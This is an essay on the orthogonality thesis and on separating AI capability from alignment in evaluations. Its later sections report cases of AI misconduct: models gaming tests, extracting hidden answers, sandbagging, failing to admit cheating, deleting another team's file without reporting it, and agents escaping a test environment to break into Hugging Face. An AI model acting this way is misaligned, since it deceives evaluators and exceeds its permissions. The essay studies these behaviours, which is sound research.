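No such agreement is possible if we include every computable environment, as Legg and Hutter wanted to. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all of these environments and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that from then on always rewards one of them and gives the other nothing. Such environments are contrived, and we have a factual reason to give them little weight, because nothing we have observed resembles them. But that reason would not help us choose between mazes and card games, since both exist in our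 world.

Agreement under most weightings is a weaker requirement, but "most" needs a definition too. In the example of the maze and the card game, A leads only if the maze has more than two thirds of the total weight. If every division of the weight counts equally, B leads in two thirds of them. If we count only divisions that give the maze at least eight times as much weight as the card game, because the maze is simpler, A always leads.

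How often rankings agree also depends on how even the agents' abilities are. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, so reasonable changes in the weights often leave the order of two people unchanged. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should not expect the same of AI, which they call "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would share. An image classifier may identify thousands of kinds of object but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They infer that such systems have no single level of intelligence. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will always give it a very different score.

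They do not think that such failures show a lack of intelligence. Humans fall for optical illusions and are far worse than dolphins at echolocation. For the same reason, they deny that a high IQ score shows broad ability in a machine. Even if IQ scores predict other abilities in humans, they may not do so in a system that works differently.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest when two systems have very different strengths. It does not show that comparisons are always arbitrary, and they accept that a chess machine is narrower than a human by almost any plausible standard. How uneven AI systems will be is an empirical question. If new models improved at nearly everything together, the choice of weights would matter less when comparing them with older models, though it could still matter when comparing them with humans.

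Often nobody needs an overall score. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays can compare systems on that task alone. The weights given to different abilities matter when a single decision depends on many of them, such as setting one limit on how capable AI may become. The people setting that limit would have to decide which abilities worry them most.

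## What thickness would and would not do to the orthogonality thesis

If "intelligent" is a term of praise, one may doubt that anything with terrible goals could deserve it. A critic of the orthogonality thesis might argue as follows:

1. To call an agent intelligent is to say that it is good in a certain way.
2. An agent with terrible final goals is not good in that way.
3. Therefore, no intelligent agent has terrible final goals.

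The same pattern works with "kind". When we call people kind, we praise the way they care about others. Someone whose ultimate aim is to make others suffer does not care about them in that way, and so is not kind. Whether the pattern also works with "intelligent" depends on what we praise when we call someone intelligent.

If "intelligent" praises how well an agent reasons or how effectively it reaches its goals, an agent with terrible goals can still be intelligent. A paperclip maximiser that foresees every attempt to stop it is reasoning superbly. Terrible goals would rule out intelligence if the praise were moral, but a critic of the orthogonality thesis needs evidence that it is. English speakers talk easily about evil geniuses, and people who expect an intelligent machine to be kind may be relying on their beliefs about machines, not on the meaning of the word.

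A critic of the orthogonality thesis could propose that to call an agent "intelligent" is to praise its good judgment in general, including its judgment about which goals are worth having. This would not be enough to refute the thesis, because a machine could judge correctly that paperclips are worthless and still make them. The critic would also have to propose that the word is used to praise agents for wanting what they judge to be worthwhile.

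Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is only about which agents we may call intelligent. If "murder" means wrongful killing, there can be no justified murders, but people can still kill in self-defence. Likewise, if "intelligent" excluded agents with terrible goals, we would need another word for what a paperclip maximiser was good at, but it could still plan better than we do.

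### Whether a murderer can be courageous

Philosophers have discussed the same problem about courage. In her 1978 essay "Virtues and Vices", Philippa Foot asked whether we should call a sordid murder an act of courage if the killer faced real danger to commit it, whether for gain or to get rid of an inconvenient person.

*Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blogger's imaginary argument with Foot, quotes much of her discussion. Foot had no doubt that the murderer was not a coward. He lacks the second defect of cowardice, which another villain might have had, though it might have been useful, since, as Aquinas remarked, a blind horse is better off slow. Foot considered saying that the man has courage but that it is not a virtue in him. She objected that his courage may also help him do many good things for his family and friends, so one bad action cannot settle whether it is a virtue.

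In her own answer, reproduced in the blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), Foot compares courage to arsenic, which is a poison but does not act as one everywhere it is found. Similarly, courage is a virtue because it has the power to produce good action, but it "is not operating as a virtue" when a murderer uses it for a bad end. She thought this explained why we can speak of the murderer's courage, and say that the murder took courage, but find it strange to call the murder a courageous act.

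A chemist might invent an untraceable poison, predict which relative the police will suspect, and kill her uncle for his money. By analogy with Foot's answer, she still has intelligence, though it is not operating as a good quality here. Foot noticed that we resist calling a murder "a courageous act", but we feel less resistance to calling the chemist's plan "intelligent". It is therefore easier to accept that the chemist has intelligence than that a murderer has courage.

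The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) interprets Foot more strictly. It takes her to mean that courage is mastery of fear in the pursuit of good ends, so a fearless murderer may be bold or daring but only seems courageous. In 1989 Foot added that we may speak of an act of courage if the evil end is distant from the act, as when a man saves his companions during an unjust war. Someone who took the strict view of intelligence would call the poisoner cunning but not intelligent. But she would be just as hard to catch, and Bostrom could restate his thesis as a claim about cunning.

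The word "wisdom" already has the evaluative meaning that the critic wants "intelligence" to have. Foot held that wisdom, unlike courage, always operates as a virtue. It includes knowing which ends are worth pursuing, and she thought people could acquire it without exceptional intelligence if they cared enough. An agent with terrible goals is not wise, and Bostrom never claimed that such an agent would be.

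Foot's discussion also suggests a difference between the murderer and the machine. She hesitated to say that the murderer's courage was not a virtue in him, because it would often do good. A paperclip maximiser's intelligence would do good only by accident, so we might well deny that intelligence is a good quality in such a machine, while still calling the machine intelligent.

### Levels of intelligence

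Choosing and weighting tasks requires value judgments, which create a different problem. Bostrom's thesis is about "any level of intelligence", but two agents with different strengths may swap ranks when the weights change. "Any level" has a definite meaning only if we can meaningfully compare different environments and combine them on one scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that Legg and Hutter's formula assumes we can.

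The orthogonality thesis does not depend on any particular way of weighting abilities to produce an intelligence score. An agent's profile, as the term is used here, is a complete list of what it can do and how well. If more or less any profile could go with more or less any final goal, then so could any achievable score, whatever weights we choose, because a score depends only on the profile and the weights. Changing the weights may change which of two agents we call more intelligent, but it does not change what either of them wants.

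Alexander and Hutter (2021) even welcome the dependence on weights, suggesting in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that it may reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could give chess more weight by choosing a reference machine on which chess is especially easy to program. Choosing that machine would reflect an interest in chess, but a cruel player and a kind one could still get the same score.

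### Tasks on which goals affect the score

This defence assumes that an agent's goals do not affect its profile, but on some tasks they do. A machine with cruel aims can pass an ethics exam if it has a reason to, but it would probably fail a test of whether it treats people well when it thinks nobody is watching. If test designers count such conduct as part of intelligence, some goals will lower an agent's score, because the test partly measures goals.

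Cooperation is a more interesting case, because it seems to be an ordinary practical skill. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game between an AI and a woman, Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. The AI promises her a reward for being nice. Once she has been nice, it gains nothing by keeping the promise, and if she expects it to break the promise, she will be mean. Suppose the AI gains 10 units if she is nice and nothing if she is mean, and loses 3 by giving the reward. It then gains 7 overall if Alice can see that keeping promises is one of its final goals, but may gain nothing if she can see that it cares only about paperclips.

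Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak version is that more or less any such combination is possible in at least one environment. They think their examples refute only the strong version. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no need to change its goals. One with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goals somewhat. Among fierce competitors, AIs might have to give up almost all their original goals to survive, and end up wanting nearly the same things.

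These goals need not be kind. An AI might come to value revenge for its own sake, so that nobody would dare attack it, or care so much about resisting blackmail that nobody would try to blackmail it. The argument also depends on others being at least partly able to see an AI's goals. If an AI could fake a love of keeping promises, it could win Alice's trust without changing its goals.

When the paperclip maximiser does worse than a machine that people trust, it does so because of how others respond to its goals. It may still reason just as well. Whether it is less intelligent depends on whether we define intelligence as skill in planning or as success.

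### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Defenders of the thesis face the opposite objection. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, it may seem obvious that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The thesis would then be irrefutable but uninformative about minds.

However, two properties can be defined independently even if some combinations of them are impossible. Nothing in the definitions of size and shape rules out a cube of rock as large as the Earth, but gravity would pull it into a ball. Similarly, Bostrom's definition of intelligence mentions no particular goal, but the way minds work could still prevent a brilliant planner from caring only about paperclips.

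*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes an objection of this kind. Heylighen argues that a system made to judge every step by a single goal would be less creative and worse at reaching even that goal. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots, software bugs and countless other things, as well as how its solutions interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but brings rust. This may not rule out a single final goal, since a builder who cares only about finishing a house can still follow rules of thumb about rust. But Heylighen's objection is not a contradiction, as it would be if the thesis were true by definition.

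In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if we take it literally. An agent might want to prove a statement that, for logical reasons, a more intelligent version of itself could never prove, so becoming more intelligent would defeat its purpose. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also says the thesis is trivially true of designs with a separate, replaceable goal function but needs further argument for neural networks and human brains.

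The thesis would be true by definition if "intelligent" applied only to agents that would be equally skilled with any other goal. But it would then be an open question whether any agent could be intelligent in this sense, and Heylighen would presumably say that none could.

Other definitions that mention goals make the thesis false. Alexander and Hutter extend Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence to environments that can punish as well as reward. Suppose there are only two environments, each with a weight of 1/8. In one, pulling the left lever earns a total reward of 1 and pulling the right lever earns −1. In the other, the results are reversed. The scores of three agents might be:

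| Agent | Reward in each environment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks rewards | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Seeks punishments | −0.9 and −0.9 | −0.225 |
| Always pulls the left lever | 1 and −1 | 0 |

The agent that seeks punishments learns what each lever does as well as the agent that seeks rewards, but its goal gives it a negative score. On this measure, no agent that consistently seeks punishment can be highly intelligent. Alexander and Hutter note that ignoring the minus sign would fit Bostrom's thesis better. After all, answering every question wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as answering every question right. They regard the two measures as equally valid, since the first measures performance and the second measures the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

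Ignoring the minus sign does not help every agent with unusual goals. Alexander and Hutter prove that if each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, an agent whose actions never depend on its rewards scores 0. A machine that was brilliant at making paperclips but ignored the tester's rewards could be such an agent.

### Whether reasoning includes moral insight

Some moral realists think that Bostrom's definition separates skill at finding means to ends from the rest of reasoning. They see this skill as part of a general ability to discover truths, so they think a mind that can work out calculus should also be able to work out that suffering is bad. On their view, expecting it to reason well only about means would be like expecting it to understand all of physics except black holes.

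The dispute is partly about what reasoning can do. An opponent may say that reasoning makes beliefs and values more consistent, and that a desire for nothing but paperclips may already be consistent. Realists reply that reasoning also produces new insights. For example, someone who has never thought about cruelty may come to see that it is wrong without first noticing a contradiction.

Häggström adds that failing to accept a moral claim shows a lack of intelligence only if the claim is true. Intelligent agents also avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If there were no moral truths, a very intelligent machine might reject moral claims for the same reason.

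The realist argument matters more than the argument from praise because it concerns what minds can do. Suppose nobody could become extremely good at planning without gaining moral insight, and moral insight always brought enough motivation to act on it, as a strong form of moral internalism implies. The orthogonality thesis would then be false even under Bostrom's neutral definition of intelligence. But if a realist only wants to use "intelligence" for both planning and moral insight, the disagreement is about a word. Chang, who uses "wisdom" for judging goals, accepts that orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom.

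### What is possible and what is likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility:** an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was.
- **Serious risk:** there is a substantial chance that a highly intelligent AI will have dangerous goals.
- **Independence:** knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us nothing about its goals.

Bostrom's thesis is a claim about possibility. The name makes it easy to confuse with a claim about independence, because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. But Bostrom himself thinks simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, which is a claim about likelihood.

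Suppose 50 of 100 weak AI systems have dangerous goals, but only one of 100 strong systems does. That one system shows that high intelligence and dangerous goals can be combined. But intelligence and goals are not independent, because learning that a system is strong lowers the chance that it has dangerous goals from 25.5% (51 of 200) to 1%.

Independence would not show that dangerous goals were likely either. If all 200 systems had good goals, knowing a system's strength would again not help us predict its goals. To conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous, we would also have to assume something like that its goals will be drawn at random from all possible goals, most of which leave no room for human beings.

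Developers do not choose goals at random. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first advanced AIs with particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For these developers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) likewise warns against expecting people to build something just because it is possible, so it argues separately that training could produce dangerous goals.

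Evidence about likelihood has to come from actual minds and from how people build AI systems. Armstrong mentions scientists as different as the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme during the Second World War. He takes their differences as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics, but a few famous scientists are too small a sample to measure the effect. Heylighen's observations about language models also concern likelihood. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong", because it has learned from what people write. This is a reason to expect decent answers from such systems, but it does not show that an equally capable system with terrible goals is impossible.

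The argument for AI risk depends on the claim that the risk is serious, which the possibility of dangerous goals only partly supports. Tarsney's version also relies on the difficulty of alignment, but it does not require intelligence and goals to be independent. If one dangerous system could kill everyone, there would be very good reason for caution even if only 1% of strong systems were dangerous. If the chance were one in a trillion, the possibility thesis would still be true but would give us little reason to worry. Whether "intelligent" is a thick term does not affect these probabilities.

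### The thesis without the word "intelligence"

The simplest way to avoid the dispute about praise is to restate the thesis without the word "intelligence":

> More or less any degree of power to bring about outcomes could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom came close to saying this in 2012, when he warned that questions about whether a system is rational or moral should not make us overlook systems that fail such standards but are "nevertheless very powerful". *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* states the thesis in terms of optimization power instead of intelligence. It says that an optimizer with any achievable amount of this power could exist and pursue any state of the world.

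The restatement helps separate objections about the word "intelligent" from objections about minds. A critic who thinks "intelligent" is moral praise has no objection to the new version on that ground. Heylighen and the moral realists can still object, because they doubt that a mind with terrible goals could be so effective.

But power is not quite what Bostrom meant by intelligence. A foolish dictator with nuclear weapons has plenty of power, so the restated thesis can be true for reasons unrelated to planning. Power also depends on how other people react. If everyone could see that a machine wanted only paperclips, they might refuse to trade with it or try to turn it off, while helping an equally skilled machine they trusted. To keep the thesis about minds, we should compare what agents could achieve with the same resources and against the same opposition.

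Another difficulty is that degrees of power are not always comparable. Tarsney proved that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they would give it unless we know something about its final goals. Comparing two agents can raise a similar problem. If one machine can cure malaria or prevent earthquakes, and another can crash the stock market or rig elections, we may be unable to say which is more powerful without asking what someone wants to achieve. A machine that could do all four would still be more powerful than either.

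The restated thesis is therefore clearest for systems that could bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney also thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. People who fear an AI catastrophe worry most about such agents.

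## Measuring capability separately from alignment

People who evaluate AI systems face a practical version of the question behind the orthogonality thesis. They want to measure a system's capability, or what it can do, and its alignment, or how far its goals and behaviour match what people want. These properties are different, as a surgeon's skill is from her honesty, but evaluators have to infer both from the system's behaviour, which often has more than one explanation. A model that answers a question about viruses incorrectly may lack the knowledge to answer it, or may be withholding the right answer.

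### Ability and trying

Evaluators try different prompts because a model that fails at a task with one wording may succeed with another. But reliable success in some circumstances isn't enough to show that a model can do the task. It may have memorised the test questions during training, or it may be doing something else that happens to produce the right answer. For example, if a user tells a model to reply "42" to everything and then asks for 17 + 25, it will answer correctly without adding the numbers.

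Philosophers have often explained human abilities in terms of trying. In the simplest version, you can swim if you would swim if you tried. Some philosophers now apply this to AI models, holding roughly that a model can do a task if, in some circumstances, it would reliably succeed whenever it tried to. They use "trying" in a thin sense that does not require a will or conscious intentions. A model is trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

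They propose a test with two parts. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. A model adding 17 and 25 should switch from 42 to 43 when 18 replaces 17, but still answer 42 if the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. The model that was told to say 42 fails the first part. A model that passes both parts can still get the sum wrong, which counts as a failed attempt at the task.

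On this account, an evaluator estimates a capability by trying several kinds of prompt, setting aside the answers that were not attempts at the task, and calculating how often the attempts succeed. Suppose two models each receive 100 chemistry questions. Model A declines to answer 50 and gets 45 of the others right. Model B attempts all 100 and gets 60 right. B has the higher overall score, 60% against 45%, but A succeeds in 90% of its attempts, compared with 60% for B.

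Whether A is better at chemistry depends on why it declined some questions. If its developers trained it to avoid certain chemicals, and questions about them are no harder than the rest, 90% is a fair estimate of its skill. If it declined the questions it found difficult, 90% is too high. Estimating its skill from the score therefore requires an assumption about what it was trying to do.

The two-part test will not always supply that assumption. A model that works out each sum correctly and then adds one would pass both parts, because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording. It would seem to be trying to add and failing every time, although "the sum plus one" explains its answers better. An evaluator would soon notice this pattern, but a model that deliberately missed only the hardest questions would be much more difficult to catch, since a weaker model would miss the same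 ones. Researchers might then need to examine the model's internal computations as well as its answers.

But the assumption concerns only the model's immediate aim. A paperclip maximiser might do its best in a chemistry exam because a good mark would get it into a laboratory, and the exam would still measure its skill.

This account also helps explain what safety training does. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and the models then produce hate speech far less often. But unusual prompts can still get them to produce it, and a little further training can undo the change. Safety training seems to make models less likely to produce hate speech while leaving their ability to produce it about the same.

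An imaginary model with perfect safety training is a harder case. No prompt could get it to try to write hate speech, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The account then implies that the model has the ability, which many people would deny. Defenders of the account could add that the model must also have some real chance of doing something that would lead to success. With this addition, perfect alignment training would remove a capability, so capability and alignment would not be completely separate. Existing training is far from perfect, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if someone misused it should assume that the ability is still there.

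### Following instructions

To follow instructions, a model needs both the skill to carry them out and a tendency to do as it is told. Tests of instruction-following therefore measure capability and alignment together, although developers often report the results as alignment.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes two such tests. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn conversations, which another language model grades by criteria meant to match human preferences. Suppose a user asks two chatbots how many days there are between two dates. Both try to help, but one miscounts, so the user votes for the other. The winner's alignment score rises even though the two differed only in arithmetic.

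Researchers disagree about whether alignment of this kind is a separate subject. Some distinguish a system's capabilities from its "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct it towards a goal. Others reply that people prefer clever assistants, so training a system to satisfy their preferences mostly makes it cleverer. Ren and colleagues consider such intuitive arguments unreliable and prefer to look at the data. Both sides may be right, since the first describes a property and the second describes a common way of measuring it.

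Evaluators can better separate skill from obedience by using instructions that take almost no skill to follow. A model that writes 53 words when asked for 50 may be bad at counting, but lack of skill is a poor explanation when a model searches the internet after being told not to. Evaluators can therefore attach an easy rule to a difficult task and score separately whether the model solved the task and whether it followed the rule.

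### How to score a run in which a model cheats

A problem arises when a model gets the right result by breaking the rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had to decide how to treat such runs in its best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

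METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR was going to use. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these runs:

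| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success raises the horizon at least 24-fold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

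The account of ability in terms of trying seems to favour excluding the cheated runs, because in them the model was not attempting the task METR had set. But a model may cheat mainly on tasks it cannot do honestly. Suppose it gets ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. It honestly solves nine easy tasks and one hard one, passes eight hard ones by cheating, and honestly fails the remaining two. Its success rate is 10/20, or 50%, if cheating counts as failure, and 18/20, or 90%, if cheating counts as success. Excluding the eight cheated runs gives 10/12, or 83%, which is misleadingly high if the model would have failed most of those tasks without cheating. METR had a similar problem, because excluding the cheated runs removed all its data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

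The best way to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that plans to use a model for programming should count cheating as failure, because it wants working software and not a program that fools the tests. Someone worried about how much a hostile system could achieve has less reason to do so, because such a system would not keep to the rules. Extracting a hidden answer takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure.

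An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A single score could not show that the break-in was a failed attempt at the test, serious misconduct, and better evidence of hacking skill than many correct answers would have been.

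"Cheating" is a thick term, but METR defines it in purely descriptive terms. A model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task does not allow. As with hypersegregation, people can count cases the same way whether or not they disapprove of them.

But evaluators still have to decide what a task allows. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan, the company that designed the test, counts crossing this kind of boundary as cheating. A more forgiving evaluator might call it carelessness and treat it as a lack of competence.

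### How often models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at whether more capable models cheat more in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a sequence of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Such a pattern might lead evaluators to suspect that the same training produced both the capability and the cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models showed no clear tendency to do it more or less. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how much a model cheats.

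The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists some of the rates, each from 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. Finding no trend among a few models with similar rates is weak evidence that none exists.

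The differences are much larger in a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, including four that InternetUA reports:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
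| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The last model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the first. Cheating rates for three models from one developer range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so rates vary within a company as well as between companies. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most capable public models, which is good evidence that a highly capable model need not cheat often. However, a strong model may cheat less partly because it can do more of the tasks honestly. To test this, researchers could compare how often models cheat on tasks that are equally hard for each model.

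A low rate may also mean that a model hides its cheating well. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but it would be unfair to treat every improvement as concealment. METR thinks that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment.

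Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

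Efroni (2026) deliberately builds loopholes into the tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Because the designers know where the loopholes are, a program can record each time a model uses one, without relying on a human or another AI to recognise cheating. The count excludes cheating through any other loopholes a model might find.

Instructions greatly affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1%. One model's pass rate was five times its rate of honest solutions.

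The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under at least one of the prompts meant to prevent it. The models also cheated in different ways, with fewer internet searches and more attempts to get the answer from the test system itself.

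A model's behavior also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

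A single cheating rate therefore describes a model's behavior only in a particular setting. Capability scores also depend on the setting, but evaluators can address this by looking for the conditions that bring out each model's best performance. Someone who has once run a mile in five minutes was able to do it, even if they usually jog. A model's best behavior is a poor measure of a tendency such as cheating. To measure that, evaluators need to know what the model does across the range of conditions it will actually meet, including those where others behave badly. One test under one set of conditions will rarely measure both capability and tendencies well.

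### Correlations between safety and capability scores

Another way to see whether the two properties come apart is to compare scores across many models. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 with 26 language models that developers had trained to chat or follow instructions, and separately with 27 base models, which had not had this training. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
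2. They calculated the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Each model's value on it was its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

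The capability score resembles g, the general factor in human mental tests, and the measure of agreement between rankings is named after the same Charles Spearman. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

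Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. For four of the models, the two ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The results for the two alignment tests were not much lower:

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
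|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

MT-Bench's correlation with the general capability score was at least as high as the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.675. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks. They warn that a company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its "safety" scores as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing.

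These correlations are good evidence about the tests, but they do not show that more capable models have better aims. People vote for correct and well-written answers on Chatbot Arena, so more capable models would do well there even if only their capability had improved. The correlation might be very different for a test of whether a model keeps to a simple rule when breaking it would help. AISI's comparison of cheating rates is closer to such a test and found no clear trend, though it covered far fewer models.

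Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on goals that they can separate statistically from general capability. This is sensible advice about where to focus, because developers will improve capability anyway. But a property that improves with capability can still be part of safety. If a more capable surgical robot makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its patients are safer. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capability also does not make a benchmark a good measure of alignment. For example, a test that gave models random scores would have a correlation close to zero.

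### Narrow training with broad effects

Correlations show how properties vary among the models that developers happened to build. Experiments can reveal more, because researchers change a model's training and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. When users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become broadly misaligned.

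Both groups of models learned to write insecure code, but only one group's behaviour changed widely. This suggests that the apparent purpose of a skill can affect a model's tendencies more than the skill itself. It is also evidence that capability and alignment can change separately, though it would be stronger if the models' general abilities had stayed the same. If training had also made a model worse at mathematics and ordinary conversation, some of its strange answers might be signs of damage. Researchers therefore need to compare both capability scores and the frequency of bad behaviour before and after such training.

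Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven, since some test questions bring out much more bad behaviour than others. They recorded the original models' activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text, while the models read the test questions. These activations could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training. What a model learned before that training therefore seems to influence how it will misbehave afterwards.

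Zhang and colleagues also varied how learning proceeded during training, to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but stayed better aligned in general. They found no strong examples. Learning the task and becoming misaligned are different things, but they were hard to separate in these experiments. Because the task was narrow, the result does not show that general capability is equally hard to separate from alignment.

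Training for capability can affect alignment, because a model that cheats undetected earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A fault in measuring capability there helped cause a problem with alignment.

### Trained models and possible agents

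If researchers tested a thousand models and found that the more capable ones were always better aligned, the result would not refute the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is only about what is possible, and a sample of existing models can leave out combinations of capability and alignment that someone could have built.

The correlation between capability and alignment could also result from developers' choices about which models to build and how to train them. A company that can afford to train a very capable model can usually afford more safety training too, and has a reputation to protect. Its models may therefore be both more capable and better aligned, but this would not show that nobody could build a very capable model that is badly aligned.

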